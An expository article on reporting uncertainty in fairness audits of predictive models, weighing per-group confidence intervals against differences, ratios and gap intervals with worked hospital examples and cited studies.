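# Reporting confidence intervals for each group in fairness comparisons

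## The proposal to report an interval for every group

A fairness audit checks whether a predictive model works equally well for different groups of people. The auditor takes cases with known outcomes, groups them by an attribute such as sex, age or ethnicity, and compares the same measure of the model's behaviour across the groups. Groups usually differ in size, and a rate computed on a few dozen people can be far off by chance, so the auditor also has to convey how uncertain each number is. In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) proposed that the auditor report a confidence interval for every metric in every group, leave out differences, ratios and significance tests, and let someone who knows the setting judge which gaps matter.

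Suppose a hospital uses a model to select patients for a follow-up scan, and an auditor finds that the model selected 12 of 40 patients in group A and 80 of 200 in group B. Wang uses these counts for an unnamed decision system in *A Statistics Primer for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026). The observed selection rate is higher in group B, at 40% compared with 30% in group A. But group A has only 40 patients, and if the model had selected three or four more of them, the two rates would have been about the same.

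### Metrics within a group

A group metric is any measure of the model's behaviour that the auditor computes within one group. The simplest is the selection rate, the share of the group that the model selects. This rate is 12/40, or 0.30, in group A and 80/200, or 0.40, in group B.

Selection rates don't reflect who needed the scan. Suppose doctors later find the disease in 15 of the 40 patients in group A, and the model had selected 9 of those 15 and 3 of the 25 healthy patients. The base rate, the share of a group that truly has the outcome the model predicts, is then 15/40, or 0.375. The true positive rate, the share of people with the outcome whom the model selects, is 9/15, or 0.60. The false positive rate, the share of people without the outcome whom the model selects, is 3/25, or 0.12. These last two error rates each use only part of the group, so in an audit with 40 people in group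 A, the estimate of the true positive rate is based on only 15 of them.

Many models output a risk score between 0 and 1 rather than selecting people directly. A hospital or court then acts on scores above some threshold, or shows the score to a doctor or judge. Two properties describe the score itself. The first is calibration, which means that scores match observed frequencies. Among people in a group who receive a score of 0.3, about 30% should have the outcome. With outcome *Y*, score *R* and group *G*, calibration by group requires P(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *r*, *G* = *g*) = *r* for every score and every group. A model that gives every patient their group's base rate is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for distinguishing between patients in the same group.

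So auditors also measure how well the score separates people with the outcome from people without it. The usual metric is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Group A has 15 × 25 = 375 such pairs, and its AUROC is the share ranked correctly, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

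### Intervals, coverage and p-values

The 40 patients in group A are a sample, and another 40 would have given a somewhat different rate. A confidence interval is a range that the auditor computes from the sample, using a fixed method designed so that a stated share of the intervals from many repeated samples, usually 95%, would contain the true value. Coverage is the share that actually would. As Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, coverage describes the intervals over many samples, so a 95% interval does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular interval contains the true value.

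The choice of method matters, even for a simple rate. Textbooks mostly teach the Wald interval, which takes the observed rate p̂ and adds and subtracts z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated its exact coverage, which is how often the interval contains the true rate. With 40 cases and a true rate of one half, the nominal 95% interval has a coverage of only 91.9%. More data do not reliably help. At the same true rate, coverage is 95.1% with 17 cases and 90.4% with 18. For samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend the Wilson interval or the very similar Jeffreys interval. Wang also points auditors with small groups to the Wilson interval.

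The Wilson interval contains every candidate rate p₀ that lies within z√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n) of the observed rate. The only change from the Wald method is that the spread depends on the candidate rate and not on the observed one. Solving for p₀, with *x* people selected out of *n*, gives

$$\frac{x + z^2/2}{n + z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p) + \frac{z^2}{4}}$$

For group A, *z*² is 3.84, the midpoint is 13.92/43.84 = 0.3175, and the half-width is 1.96 × √9.36 / 43.84 = 0.1368. For group B the midpoint is 81.92/203.84 = 0.4019 and the half-width is 0.0673. An auditor who followed the 2023 proposal would report selection rates like this:

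| Group | Selected | Selection rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 40 | 0.30 | 0.18 to 0.45 |
| B | 80 of 200 | 0.40 | 0.33 to 0.47 |

Group A's interval is about twice as wide as group B's. The error rate estimates are even less precise. For group A, the same formula gives an interval of 0.36 to 0.80 for the true positive rate and 0.04 to 0.30 for the false positive rate.

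The midpoint for group A is a little above the observed 0.30. Kahouadji (2025) shows in *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* that this midpoint is the rate the auditor would get after adding *z*², or roughly four, imaginary cases to the sample, half of them selected. This shift shrinks as the sample grows. Kahouadji also simulated every sample size from 1 to 100 with true rates from 0.01 to 0.99. Wilson intervals reached at least 95% coverage in 61% of these combinations, compared with 14% for Wald intervals. This scoring is harsh, since it counts 94.9% coverage as a failure just as it does 80%, but it shows that the "95%" on a per-group interval is approximate even with a good method.

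Metrics such as calibration error have no such formula, so auditors use the bootstrap, which imitates repeated sampling by drawing new samples from the existing data. Petersen and colleagues take the test cases that belong to one group, draw the same number of cases from them with replacement, and recompute the metric. They do this 200 times, and the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. Two hundred resamples is a modest number, because each end of the interval then depends on about five extreme values. The bootstrap also fails when the observed rate is 0 or 1. If a model selects nobody in a group of 12, every resample will have nobody selected either, and the bootstrap interval shrinks to the single point 0, while the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 0.24. Petersen and colleagues impose minimum group sizes in their analyses, which makes this failure less likely.

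All of these intervals account only for random sampling error. They don't account for the error that arises if the hospital recorded the disease less reliably in one group than in the other, or if the 40 patients are unrepresentative of the people the model will be used on. The formulas also assume independent cases, so an auditor who counts the same patient five times will get intervals that are too narrow.

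The last term is the p-value, which is used in the significance tests that the proposal leaves out. A test starts from a hypothesis, most often that the true gap is zero. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if that hypothesis and all the test's other assumptions were true. It is not the probability that the hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is 0.05 or less.

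### What Petersen and colleagues recommend

Petersen and colleagues presented their paper at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Chicago in June 2023. They want to judge the fairness of risk scores separately from the fairness of any decision later based on them, because the decision threshold and the relative harms of a missed case and a false alarm may be unknown in advance or change over time. Sometimes a doctor just looks at the score, with no formal decision rule. One can still ask that a score be about equally informative for every group, which they take to mean similar calibration and a similar ability to separate people with the outcome from people without it. Selection rates and error rates at a fixed threshold, as in the hospital example, are therefore not their main concern, but the reporting advice applies to any metric.

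The proposal appears in section 5.1 of the paper, which starts from the fact that almost every fairness analysis compares groups of different sizes. Metrics for small groups are uncertain, so the auditor has to quantify the uncertainty. In one of the paper's two case studies, it is so large that firm statements about fairness are nearly impossible. Some metrics are also biased in small samples, which intervals don't fix. The standard calibration error sorts people into bins by score and averages the absolute distance between the mean score and the observed frequency in each bin. Random noise moves those frequencies up and down, but absolute distances don't cancel out, so a small group will tend to look worse calibrated than a large one even when the model is equally well calibrated for both. A narrow interval around such a metric would be centred on the wrong value. Petersen and colleagues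 propose a corrected version that removes much of the bias.

They also require metrics that stay roughly stable when base rates differ. Precision, the share of selected people who truly have the outcome, changes a lot with the base rate. It is 9/12, or 0.75, in group A, but it would be only 0.36 in a group with the same true and false positive rates where a tenth of the patients have the disease.

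They then turn to the comparison itself, which they cover in one paragraph of eight sentences. They note that other researchers have compared all pairs of groups, or compared each group with everyone else or with the best-performing group, using either differences or ratios. Even the smaller of their own case studies has 41 groups, which makes 820 pairs for every metric. They mention hypothesis tests as a way to get "supposedly objective" statements about unfairness, but set them aside with one citation, to Greenland and colleagues. They write that the domain expert ultimately has to decide how large a difference is a problem and how sure one must be of it. So that this expert gets as much information as possible, they want the auditor to print a separate interval for every group on every metric and to leave out derived quantities. A derived quantity, or derived statistic, is any number that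 the auditor computes from several groups' metrics, such as a difference, a ratio, or the largest gap between any two groups.

Petersen and colleagues also consider it essential to accompany each metric with a detailed graph, so a table of intervals alone does not meet their request. In practice, they draw calibration curves and receiver operating characteristic curves by group.

### Three premises

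The recommendation depends on three claims, about information, tests and experts. Petersen and colleagues state these claims briefly and barely defend them. That is reasonable in a paper mostly about other things, but anyone who wants to adopt the format as a rule would need to defend them much more fully.

One argument for the proposal is that derived statistics omit information the expert needs. In the hospital example, the gap (A minus B) is −0.10 and the ratio is 0.75, and nobody could recover the rates 0.30 and 0.40 from either number alone. This is a reason to print the group values, but Petersen and colleagues want the per-group intervals *instead of* the derived numbers. An auditor who printed both rows of the table with the gap underneath would withhold nothing. Leaving the gap out needs a separate justification, perhaps that busy readers will jump to it and skip the rows, and Petersen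 and colleagues do not give one.

Petersen and colleagues claim that tests yield verdicts that are only supposedly objective. Their only support for this is a citation to Greenland and colleagues, and they do not say which of the many known problems with p-values matter most in a fairness audit. The proposed replacement, a Wilson interval, is itself built from tests, since it contains exactly those rates that a test at the 5% level would fail to reject. Dropping tests of the gap therefore removes the yes-or-no verdict but leaves the statistical assumptions unchanged.

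The lead author's later work does not follow the ban on tests. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) describes a software toolbox for checking medical imaging models across groups of patients. The toolbox gives every metric in every group a confidence interval, using the Wilson method for rates, much as the 2023 paper recommends. It also tests whether each group differs from a contrasting group, corrects the p-values for the number of tests, and marks significant results with asterisks. Sutariya and Petersen do not discuss the earlier advice, so calling this a retraction would go too far. But they present such tests as a way to assess whether an apparent difference might be "purely due to chance", which readers of the 2023 format have to judge by eye.

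Petersen and colleagues claim that somebody who knows the setting must decide how large and how certain a gap has to be before it counts as a problem. The part about size is hard to dispute. Whether ten percentage points matter depends on what the scan is for and what happens to the patients who miss it, and no formula includes that information. An expert could settle the question before seeing any data by fixing a decision margin, the size above which a gap matters, but Petersen and colleagues do not ask for one. They also do not say who the expert is or what should happen when two experts disagree, and they offer no evidence that people can correctly judge the gaps between groups from a column of separate intervals.

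That last omission matters because they ask the expert to judge the differences between groups and how certain those differences are, while the report gives the certainty of each group's own value. In the example, the expert receives 0.18 to 0.45 for group A and 0.33 to 0.47 for group B, and has to work out from these how large or small the true gap could be. Wang instead advises computing an interval for the gap when the gap is the question.

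## What a difference or ratio leaves out

Petersen and colleagues' first premise is that an expert who sees only a derived statistic is missing information. The arithmetic supports this, since different pairs of rates can give the same difference or ratio. The hospital's difference of −0.10 could come from selection rates of 0.30 and 0.40 or from rates of 0.85 and 0.95. A ratio of 0.75 could come from 0.30 and 0.40 or from 0.03 and 0.04.

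Leaving out the group rates matters most when they are close to zero. Suppose a model wrongly flags 2% of the healthy people in one group and 1% in another. The false positive rates differ by only one percentage point, but healthy people in the first group are twice as likely to get a false alarm. If the rates were 51% and 50%, the difference would be the same, but the two groups would be almost equally likely to get one. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of fair learning, uses the same two pairs of numbers to argue for ratios. But a ratio of 2 also fits rates of 80% and 40%, where the first group has 4,000 more false alarms per 10,000 healthy people than the second, compared with 100 more when the rates are 2% and 1%.

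Cutoffs have the same problem. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) follows a research convention that treats a difference in selection rates below 0.1 as broadly acceptable. Selection rates of 0.10 and 0.01 would pass, even though the model would select people from one group ten times as often.

An auditor who reports both the difference and the ratio leaves out much less, though printing the two rates is easier. If *d* is the signed difference *a* − *b* and *r* is the ratio *a*/*b*, then *b* = *d*/(*r* − 1). For the hospital, −0.10/(0.75 − 1) = 0.40, which is group B's rate. The formula fails when the groups have equal rates, since a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1 fit any rate. When the rates are nearly equal, rounding makes the result imprecise. For example, a difference of 0.01 and a ratio printed as 1.02 fit any value of *b* from 0.40 to 0.67.

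### The case for ratios

Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024) start from the same problem in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*. Petersen and colleagues would drop derived statistics, but Yeh and colleagues advise using the ratio unless the application gives a specific reason to prefer the difference.

Their argument rests on a short proof. Let *h* be the higher of the two rates and *l* the lower. The absolute difference is *d* = *h* − *l*. For the ratio they use *s* = 1 − *l*/*h*, the share by which the lower rate falls short of the higher, so that 0 means equality on both measures. (If both rates are 0, they set *s* to 0.) Then

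$$s = 1 - \frac{l}{h} = \frac{h-l}{h} = \frac{d}{h}$$

No rate exceeds 1, so dividing the difference *d* by *h* to get the shortfall *s* never makes it smaller. Any upper limit on *s* therefore applies to *d* as well, so if *s* is at most 0.1, *d* is too. The reverse does not hold, because rates of 0.02 and 0.01 have a difference of 0.01 but a shortfall of 0.5. Yeh and colleagues also mistakenly write that a model within some tolerance on the ratio will meet every *smaller* tolerance on the difference. Rates of 1.0 and 0.8 give 0.2 on both measures, so they meet a ratio tolerance of 0.2 but fail a difference tolerance of 0.1.

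The range of the rates determines how far the two measures can diverge. If all rates lie between *a* and *b*, a difference *d* can correspond to any shortfall from *d*/*b* to *d*/(*a* + *d*). With rates between 0.3 and 0.7, a difference of 0.1 means a shortfall between 0.14 and 0.25. With rates between 0.01 and 0.41, the same difference can mean a shortfall between 0.24 and 0.91. When the range is narrow and far from zero, the choice between measures hardly matters, and Yeh and colleagues give a formula for converting one into the other, with an error below 0.05 for rates between 0.85 and 0.94.

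They then checked which combinations real data allow. The COMPAS dataset has defendants' criminal records, which they grouped by race. The LIAR dataset has political statements labeled as lies or not, which they grouped by the speaker's party. In each setting they drew random parameters for a simple model (a logistic regression) 1.5 million times and measured its accuracy, false positive rate and false negative rate in both groups. The false negative rate is the share of cases with the outcome that the model misses.

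Accuracy mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and in that range the difference and the shortfall lay almost on a straight line. Error rates ranged from 0 to 1, and the same difference could occur with very different shortfalls. When Yeh and colleagues removed race or party and its proxies from the inputs, the differences in error rates became small, but the shortfalls still ranged from 0 to 1. A model without this information can't easily treat everyone in a group alike, so the difference tends to be small even if the developer does nothing to reduce it. Promising a small difference therefore commits the developer to very little.

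Randomly drawn models show what is possible but not what developers would deploy, so Yeh and colleagues also trained models to be both accurate and fair. When they added a penalty for unfairness to the usual training objective, the choice of measure for the penalty made almost no difference. They also tried a Seldonian algorithm, which is designed to guarantee with high confidence that a model stays within a fairness limit. On COMPAS, models with a limit on the difference in false negative rates still had widely varying shortfalls, while models with a limit on the ratio stayed close to a line. The advantage of the ratio therefore depends on the training method. Yeh and colleagues call the ratio the safer option because they have no proof of when the two measures will agree.

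They also asked five teams why they had picked one measure over the other. The teams had published papers at the 2021 and 2022 meetings of the conference where Petersen and colleagues later presented theirs. All five had used differences because earlier papers did. Five is a small sample, but none of the teams gave a reason not to switch.

The claim that the ratio is stricter holds only if both measures have the same tolerance, and in practice they often don't. The four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines limits the ratio's shortfall from 1 to 0.2, while the conventional limit on the difference is 0.1. Because the difference equals the shortfall times the higher rate (*d* = *s* × *h*), the ratio limit is stricter when the higher rate is below 0.5 and looser when it is above. For example, selection rates of 0.90 and 0.75 pass on the ratio but fail on the difference.

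Yeh and colleagues recommend that researchers who use the difference report the ratio as well. A reader can then divide *d* by *s* to get the higher rate, and subtract *d* from that to get the lower one. But both measures are unsigned, so a reader who recovers rates of 0.02 and 0.01 still doesn't know which group has which rate.

### Counting the selected or the rejected

The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts selections or rejections. If a model selects 98% of one group and 99% of another, the ratio of selection rates is 0.99, but the ratio of rejection rates (2% and 1%) is 2. In the hospital example, group A is 0.75 times as likely as group B to be selected and 1.17 times as likely not to be selected. The difference between selection rates *a* and *b* only changes sign when the auditor counts rejections instead, because (1 − *a*) − (1 − *b*) = *b* − *a*.

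Yeh and colleagues' advice to use the ratio is incomplete, because the result depends on which rate is reported. They compare false negative rates, but many auditors report the true positive rate, which is one minus the false negative rate. False negative rates of 0.02 and 0.01 give a shortfall of 0.5, while the matching true positive rates, 0.98 and 0.99, give a shortfall of 0.01. A developer could therefore pass or fail the same model by choosing which rate to report. Someone has to decide which outcome matters before the ratio can be used as a rule. The direction of the ratio also needs care, as *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* points out, since a ratio above 1 favours a group if the outcome is a loan and counts against it if the outcome is an arrest.

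Ratios are also unstable when the denominator is close to zero. Suppose a model wrongly flags 2 of 100 healthy people in one group and 1 of 100 in the other, for a ratio of 2. With one more error in the second group, the ratio is 1, and with one fewer it is undefined. The difference between the rates changes by only 0.01 in either case. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025), which estimates fairness from incomplete data, warns that small shifts in the rates can change the ratio a lot, and it discards scenarios with a ratio above 5 because they may be infeasible. An auditor applying that rule would discard a real case with selection rates of 0.06 and 0.01, where the ratio is 6.

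The version that Yeh and colleagues use can't exceed 1, because they divide by the higher rate. It equals 1 whenever exactly one rate is zero, though, so rates of 0 and 0.001 look as unfair as 0 and 0.9. Than acknowledges that ratios of two tiny rates can reflect negligible fluctuations, and adds a floor *c* below which the denominator cannot fall. With a floor of 0.05, the ratio of 0.02 to 0.01 becomes 0.02/0.05, or 0.4, which no longer shows that one rate is double the other. Choosing the floor means deciding how rare a harm has to be before a doubling of it stops mattering.

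Differences are nearly useless in some fields. Face recognition systems sometimes match photos of two different people, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests how often this happens by region of birth, age and sex. It sets each system's threshold so that the overall false match rate is 0.00003. If one group had a rate of 0.00001 and another 0.0001, the difference would round to zero in most tables, even though members of the second group would be ten times as likely to be mistaken for someone else. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports the lowest and highest group rates along with their ratio, so readers can see the rates themselves.

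### The reference group

With more than two groups, the auditor also has to choose what to compare each group with. NIST calculates three ratios, dividing the worst group's rate by the best group's rate, the arithmetic mean or the geometric mean. For three groups with rates of 0.00001, 0.00001 and 0.0001, the ratios are 10, 2.5 and 4.6.

Suppose the hospital has a third group, C, in which the model selected 30 of 50 patients. Group A's rate is still 0.30, but the gap depends on the comparison:

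| Group A compared with | Reference rate | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.75 |
| Group C, which has the highest rate | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.50 |
| Everyone outside group A | 0.44 | −0.14 | 0.68 |
| All patients, including group A | 0.42 | −0.12 | 0.71 |

Researchers have used all of these. Petersen and colleagues mention the first three, and *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) compares each group with the overall population. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) uses the larger of two groups as the reference. Comparing with the overall population always makes a large group look close to average, because that group makes up most of the population. Picking the highest rate as the reference after seeing the data tends to exaggerate the gap in small samples. It's also easy to lose track of which group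 is in the denominator. Than defines the ratio with one group in the denominator but works the example with the other, which turns 0.5 into 2.

The choice of reference can even determine whether measured inequality rises or falls. In *Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities*, Harper, King and colleagues (2010) imagine four equally large groups with smoking rates of 50%, 40%, 30% and 10%. Then the third group's rate rises to 40% and nothing else changes. They measure inequality as the average distance from a reference rate, expressed as a percentage of that rate. With the best group as the reference, inequality rises by 11.1%, from 300% to 333%. With the population average as the reference, it falls by 7.1%. More people smoke, but the average has moved up towards the two groups that smoked most.

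### Gaps that shrink because one group loses

Even with only two groups, a difference or ratio can fail to show whether a model got better for one group or worse for the other. Suppose a cancer screening model finds 80% of the cancers in white patients and 60% of those in Black patients. A developer could narrow the gap from 20 percentage points to 10 by raising the rate for Black patients to 70%, which would catch another 100 of every 1,000 cancers in that group. Lowering the rate for white patients to 70% would narrow the gap by the same amount, but the model would miss another 100 of every 1,000 cancers in white patients. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher one would also be similar, at 0.88 in the first case and 0.86 in the second.

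In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that common fairness methods encourage levelling down, which means closing a gap by lowering the higher rate. These methods look for the most accurate model that makes the groups equal. Changing the least certain predictions loses the least accuracy, and both groups have uncertain predictions. So they turn uncertain cases into positives in the group with the lower rate and into negatives in the group with the higher rate. Raising only the lower rate would mean changing more certain predictions.

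Mittelstadt and colleagues tested fairness methods from two widely used software toolkits. They ran the example from Fairlearn's quick-start guide on census data, allowing a deeper decision tree so the model could treat men and women differently. They ran it three times, once each to equalise selection rates, true positive rates and true negative rates. Each time, the method raised the rate of the group that was behind and lowered the rate of the group that was ahead. An example from IBM's AI Fairness 360 did the same on credit data. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that this alone doesn't prove the losses were avoidable, but they point out that researchers usually report only the difference between the groups, which "makes it impossible to determine who is harmed".

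This is the best argument for the first premise, because the missing information is about people getting hurt. It supports printing the group values both before and after a change, since a single table can't show that a rate has dropped. It does not support leaving out the gap. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to choosing models by gap measures, but they still consider these measures a helpful warning that a model treats groups differently.

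### The choice of scale as a value judgement

Health researchers have argued about differences and ratios for much longer, usually calling them "absolute" and "relative" inequality. Harper and colleagues give an example in which the two moved in opposite directions. Between 1990 and 2005, US deaths from prostate cancer fell by 24 per 100,000 among Black men, to 54, and by 13 per 100,000 among white men, to about 23. The difference between the rates fell 26%, from 42.3 to 31.3. The ratio rose from 2.18 to 2.38, because deaths fell by 36% among white men but only 31% among Black men. Both calculations are correct, but several studies had used only the ratio and concluded that inequality was growing.

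When rates rise in both groups, the difference between them can grow while the ratio falls. Between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, obesity among US men rose from 13.8% to 24.1% in the less educated group and from 8.6% to 17.1% in the more educated group. The difference grew from 5.2 to 7.0 percentage points, while the ratio fell from 1.60 to 1.41.

Harper and colleagues conclude that no statistical rule settles whether to use the difference or the ratio, and that choosing a scale is already a moral judgement. They illustrate this with an imaginary intervention that cuts prostate cancer deaths to 2.2 per 100,000 Black men and 1.0 per 100,000 white men. The ratio would be 2.2, slightly above its 1990 value, so anyone who looked only at the ratio would see no progress since then. In their view, relying on the ratio alone endorses a strict egalitarian position, which values equality regardless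 of the overall level of health. That is convincing for the ratio, but they criticise the difference too little. It also leaves out the overall level, since a gap of ten points is the same whether the rates are 10% and 20% or 80% and 90%.

Many papers report only one kind of measure. King, Harper and Young (2012), in *Use of relative and absolute effect measures in reporting health inequalities*, reviewed 344 articles that ten leading medical and public health journals published in 2009. Three quarters gave only relative measures, 18% gave only absolute ones, and 7% gave both. Of the articles with only relative measures, 46% also left out the underlying risks, so readers could not work out the difference. The review covers one year and one field, but it shows that the loss Petersen and colleagues worry about happens in practice. King and colleagues suggest that convention may be one reason.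 Health researchers mostly report ratios, and the five machine learning teams reported differences because others had, so researchers in both fields may be following a value judgement that few of them made themselves.

### Group values beside both statistics

Printing only the group values, as in the 2023 format, doesn't avoid the hidden judgement in a derived statistic, because the expert still has to compare the groups. Someone who reads false positive rates of 0.02 and 0.01 in separate rows will think "one point apart" or "twice as high", and will also pick a reference group, probably without noticing. Two experts could reach opposite verdicts from the same table and never find out that they used different scales. When the auditor reports the derived statistics, others can challenge the judgement behind them.

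The alternative is to print everything. For the first two hospital groups it takes two lines:

| | Group A | Group B | A minus B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.75 |
| Not selected | 0.70 | 0.60 | +0.10 | 1.17 |

This table keeps every rate and lets readers see that the comparison depends on scale and framing, even if they would not have thought of it themselves. King and colleagues note that the main reporting guidelines for clinical trials and observational studies already recommend giving both absolute and relative measures where possible. Most authors were still not following that recommendation by 2009, so auditors may not print the full table even if it is recommended.

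The main drawback of reporting every comparison is length. For all the pairs in Petersen and colleagues' smaller case study, an auditor would have to print 1,640 differences and ratios for every metric, which is more than anyone will read, compared with 41 rows of group values. An auditor with many groups has to pick a few comparisons, ideally before seeing the results, and explain why those matter, but can still report the values for all 41 groups.

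The expert also needs to state the decision margin as either a difference or a ratio. "Ten percentage points" and "a fifth below the higher rate" are different standards. Rates of 0.90 and 0.75 fail the first but meet the second, because the gap is 15 percentage points, which is a sixth of the higher rate. The auditor has to calculate the matching difference or ratio to find out whether the model meets the expert's standard.

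## What separate intervals leave out

When a report omits the gap between two groups, readers can still find its size in the sample by subtracting one group's value from the other's, but its uncertainty is harder to recover. Many would check whether the two groups' intervals overlap, as the hospital's 0.18 to 0.45 and 0.33 to 0.47 do. Wang calls this a trap and would compute an interval for the gap instead. Petersen and colleagues' format puts the intervals side by side. They don't tell readers to judge by overlap, but they suggest no other way to compare them.

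### The standard error of a gap

An estimate's standard error (SE) measures how much the estimate would vary between repeated samples. For a rate, it is the square root in the Wald formula, so a 95% Wald interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side. The gap between two rates has its own standard error. If the groups are independent samples, an unusually high rate in one says nothing about the other, and the squared standard errors add up:

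$$SE_{gap} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

SE_gap is always less than SE_A + SE_B, just as the longest side of a right-angled triangle is shorter than the other two sides together. Two 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B), but the interval for the gap excludes zero once the gap exceeds the smaller threshold of 1.96 × SE_gap. When the gap falls between these thresholds, the separate intervals overlap even though the data are hard to reconcile with equal rates.

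Suppose a model selects 200 of 1,000 people in one group and 240 of 1,000 in another:

| | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.20 | 0.0126 | 0.175 to 0.225 |
| Second group | 0.24 | 0.0135 | 0.214 to 0.266 |
| Gap (second minus first) | 0.04 | 0.0185 | 0.004 to 0.076 |

Wilson intervals for the two groups would differ from these by about 0.001. The interval for the gap excludes zero, and the p-value is about 0.03. But the separate intervals overlap from 0.214 to 0.225, so a reader who relies on overlap would conclude that the groups might well have the same rate. With groups of this size, the gap interval excludes zero once the gap reaches 3.6 percentage points, but the separate intervals overlap until it reaches 5.1 points.

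Comparing the bottom of each interval with the top of the other gives a range of −0.011 to 0.091 for the gap. This range is 41% too wide because it assumes that one group's estimate is as far too low as its interval allows while the other's is as far too high, and both rarely happen at once.

Armstrong and Poirier (2025) explain in *Decoupling Visualization and Testing when Presenting Confidence Intervals* that two 95% intervals that don't overlap indicate a significant difference, but two that overlap somewhat may or may not. For independent groups with equal standard errors, Cumming (2009), in *Inference by eye*, puts the p-value at 0.006 when the intervals just touch. Requiring the intervals to separate therefore means using a significance threshold of about 0.006 instead of the usual 0.05. *Contrasting Diversity Values* simulated pairs of samples from populations with the same mean and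 found that their 95% intervals overlapped 99.5% of the time.

Readers who check only whether two groups' intervals overlap rarely report a gap that doesn't exist, but they miss real ones. If the true rates are 0.20 and 0.24 and an auditor samples 1,000 people per group, the interval for the difference will exclude zero in about 58% of audits, while the separate intervals will fail to overlap in only about 27%. This favours the developer, because readers who rely on overlap will dismiss the gap as noise in more than half of the audits that could have revealed it.

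An interval for the gap can exclude zero even if the gap is too small to matter. If the expert has set a decision margin of five percentage points, an interval of 0.4 to 7.6 points doesn't settle whether the gap exceeds that margin. But the expert can see this, and how small or large the gap might be, without doing any arithmetic.

### Intervals drawn for comparison

Researchers have long used the overlap rule. In *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, Schenker and Gentleman (2001) compared it with the standard test, and Cumming reports that they found more than 60 articles in health science journals that had used it. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, still lists it among common misreadings.

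One response is to change the length of the intervals so that checking whether they overlap works as a test of the difference. *The Graphical Presentation of a Collection of Means* (Goldstein and Healy, 1995) takes this approach, starting from tables of school performance, where readers want to compare whichever schools interest them. If two estimates have the same standard error *s*, the standard error of the gap between them is √2 × *s*, and a 5% test needs a gap of 1.96 × √2 × *s*, or 2.77*s*. Two intervals that extend *m* standard errors on either side of their estimates stop overlapping at a gap of 2*ms*. These thresholds are equal when *m* is 1.39, which gives a confidence level of about 83%. The simulation in *Contrasting Diversity Values* found a matching result: 83% and 84% intervals around equal means overlapped about 95% of the time.

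The right level depends on the ratio of the two standard errors. In the hospital example, group A's standard error is about twice group B's, and the right level is 86%. If it were ten times group B's, the right level would be 93%. An auditor with many groups of different sizes can't find one level that is right for every pair, so Goldstein and Healy aim for the correct error rate on average across pairs.

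Armstrong and Poirier compared 95% and 84% intervals on a published experiment in which Americans chose between a Republican and a Democratic student for a scholarship. Judging by the overlap of 95% intervals gave the wrong answer for seven of the 30 comparisons between groups of respondents, while using 84% intervals gave the right answer for all 30. They run every test first and then search for a level at which overlap agrees with the tests, and they don't recommend 84% as a general rule. This method works, but an auditor who has already tested every pair might as well report the differences between groups directly.

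An 83% interval is also a poor way to show the expert how precisely the audit measured group A's own rate. Cumming warns that readers will almost certainly mistake the shorter bars for 95% intervals, and suggests keeping the 95% intervals and learning a different rule. Under that rule, the p-value is about 0.05 or less if the overlap is no more than about half the average length of the two overlapping arms. An arm is the distance from the estimate to the end of its interval. In the example with 1,000 people per group, the overlap is 44% of the average arm, so the rule correctly indicates a p-value of about 0.05 or less.

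For two rates, Cumming's rule holds if neither overlapping arm is more than about twice the length of the other. That condition usually fails once one group is more than four times the size of the other. The hospital's group B is five times the size of group A, and one arm is 2.4 times as long as the other. Fairness audits often compare a small minority with a large majority, so this limit matters more for them than for most experiments.

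### Rebuilding the gap interval

Petersen and colleagues have a better reply available than asking readers to judge overlap, although they don't make it. When the groups are independent, two estimates and their intervals contain enough information to calculate an approximate gap interval. The method is called square-and-add, and Newcombe (2013), in *Difference between Independent Proportions and the Square-and-Add Approach*, gives it a chapter. The idea is to put the arms of the separate intervals in place of the standard errors. The gap *a* − *b* is at its lowest when *a* is low and *b* is high, so the lower limit uses the lower arm of A's interval and the upper arm of B's. With *l* and *u* for the lower and upper ends of each interval, the limits are

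$$\text{lower} = (\hat a - \hat b) - \sqrt{(\hat a - l_A)^2 + (u_B - \hat b)^2}$$

$$\text{upper} = (\hat a - \hat b) + \sqrt{(u_A - \hat a)^2 + (\hat b - l_B)^2}$$

In the hospital example, group A's rate is 0.30, and its interval extends 0.12 below and 0.15 above that. Group B's rate is 0.40, and its interval extends 0.07 on each side. For the difference, A minus B, the lower limit is −0.10 − √(0.12² + 0.07²) = −0.24, and the upper limit is −0.10 + √(0.15² + 0.07²) = 0.07. A reader could calculate these limits with a phone and the two printed rows, and the rounding to two decimals makes no visible difference.

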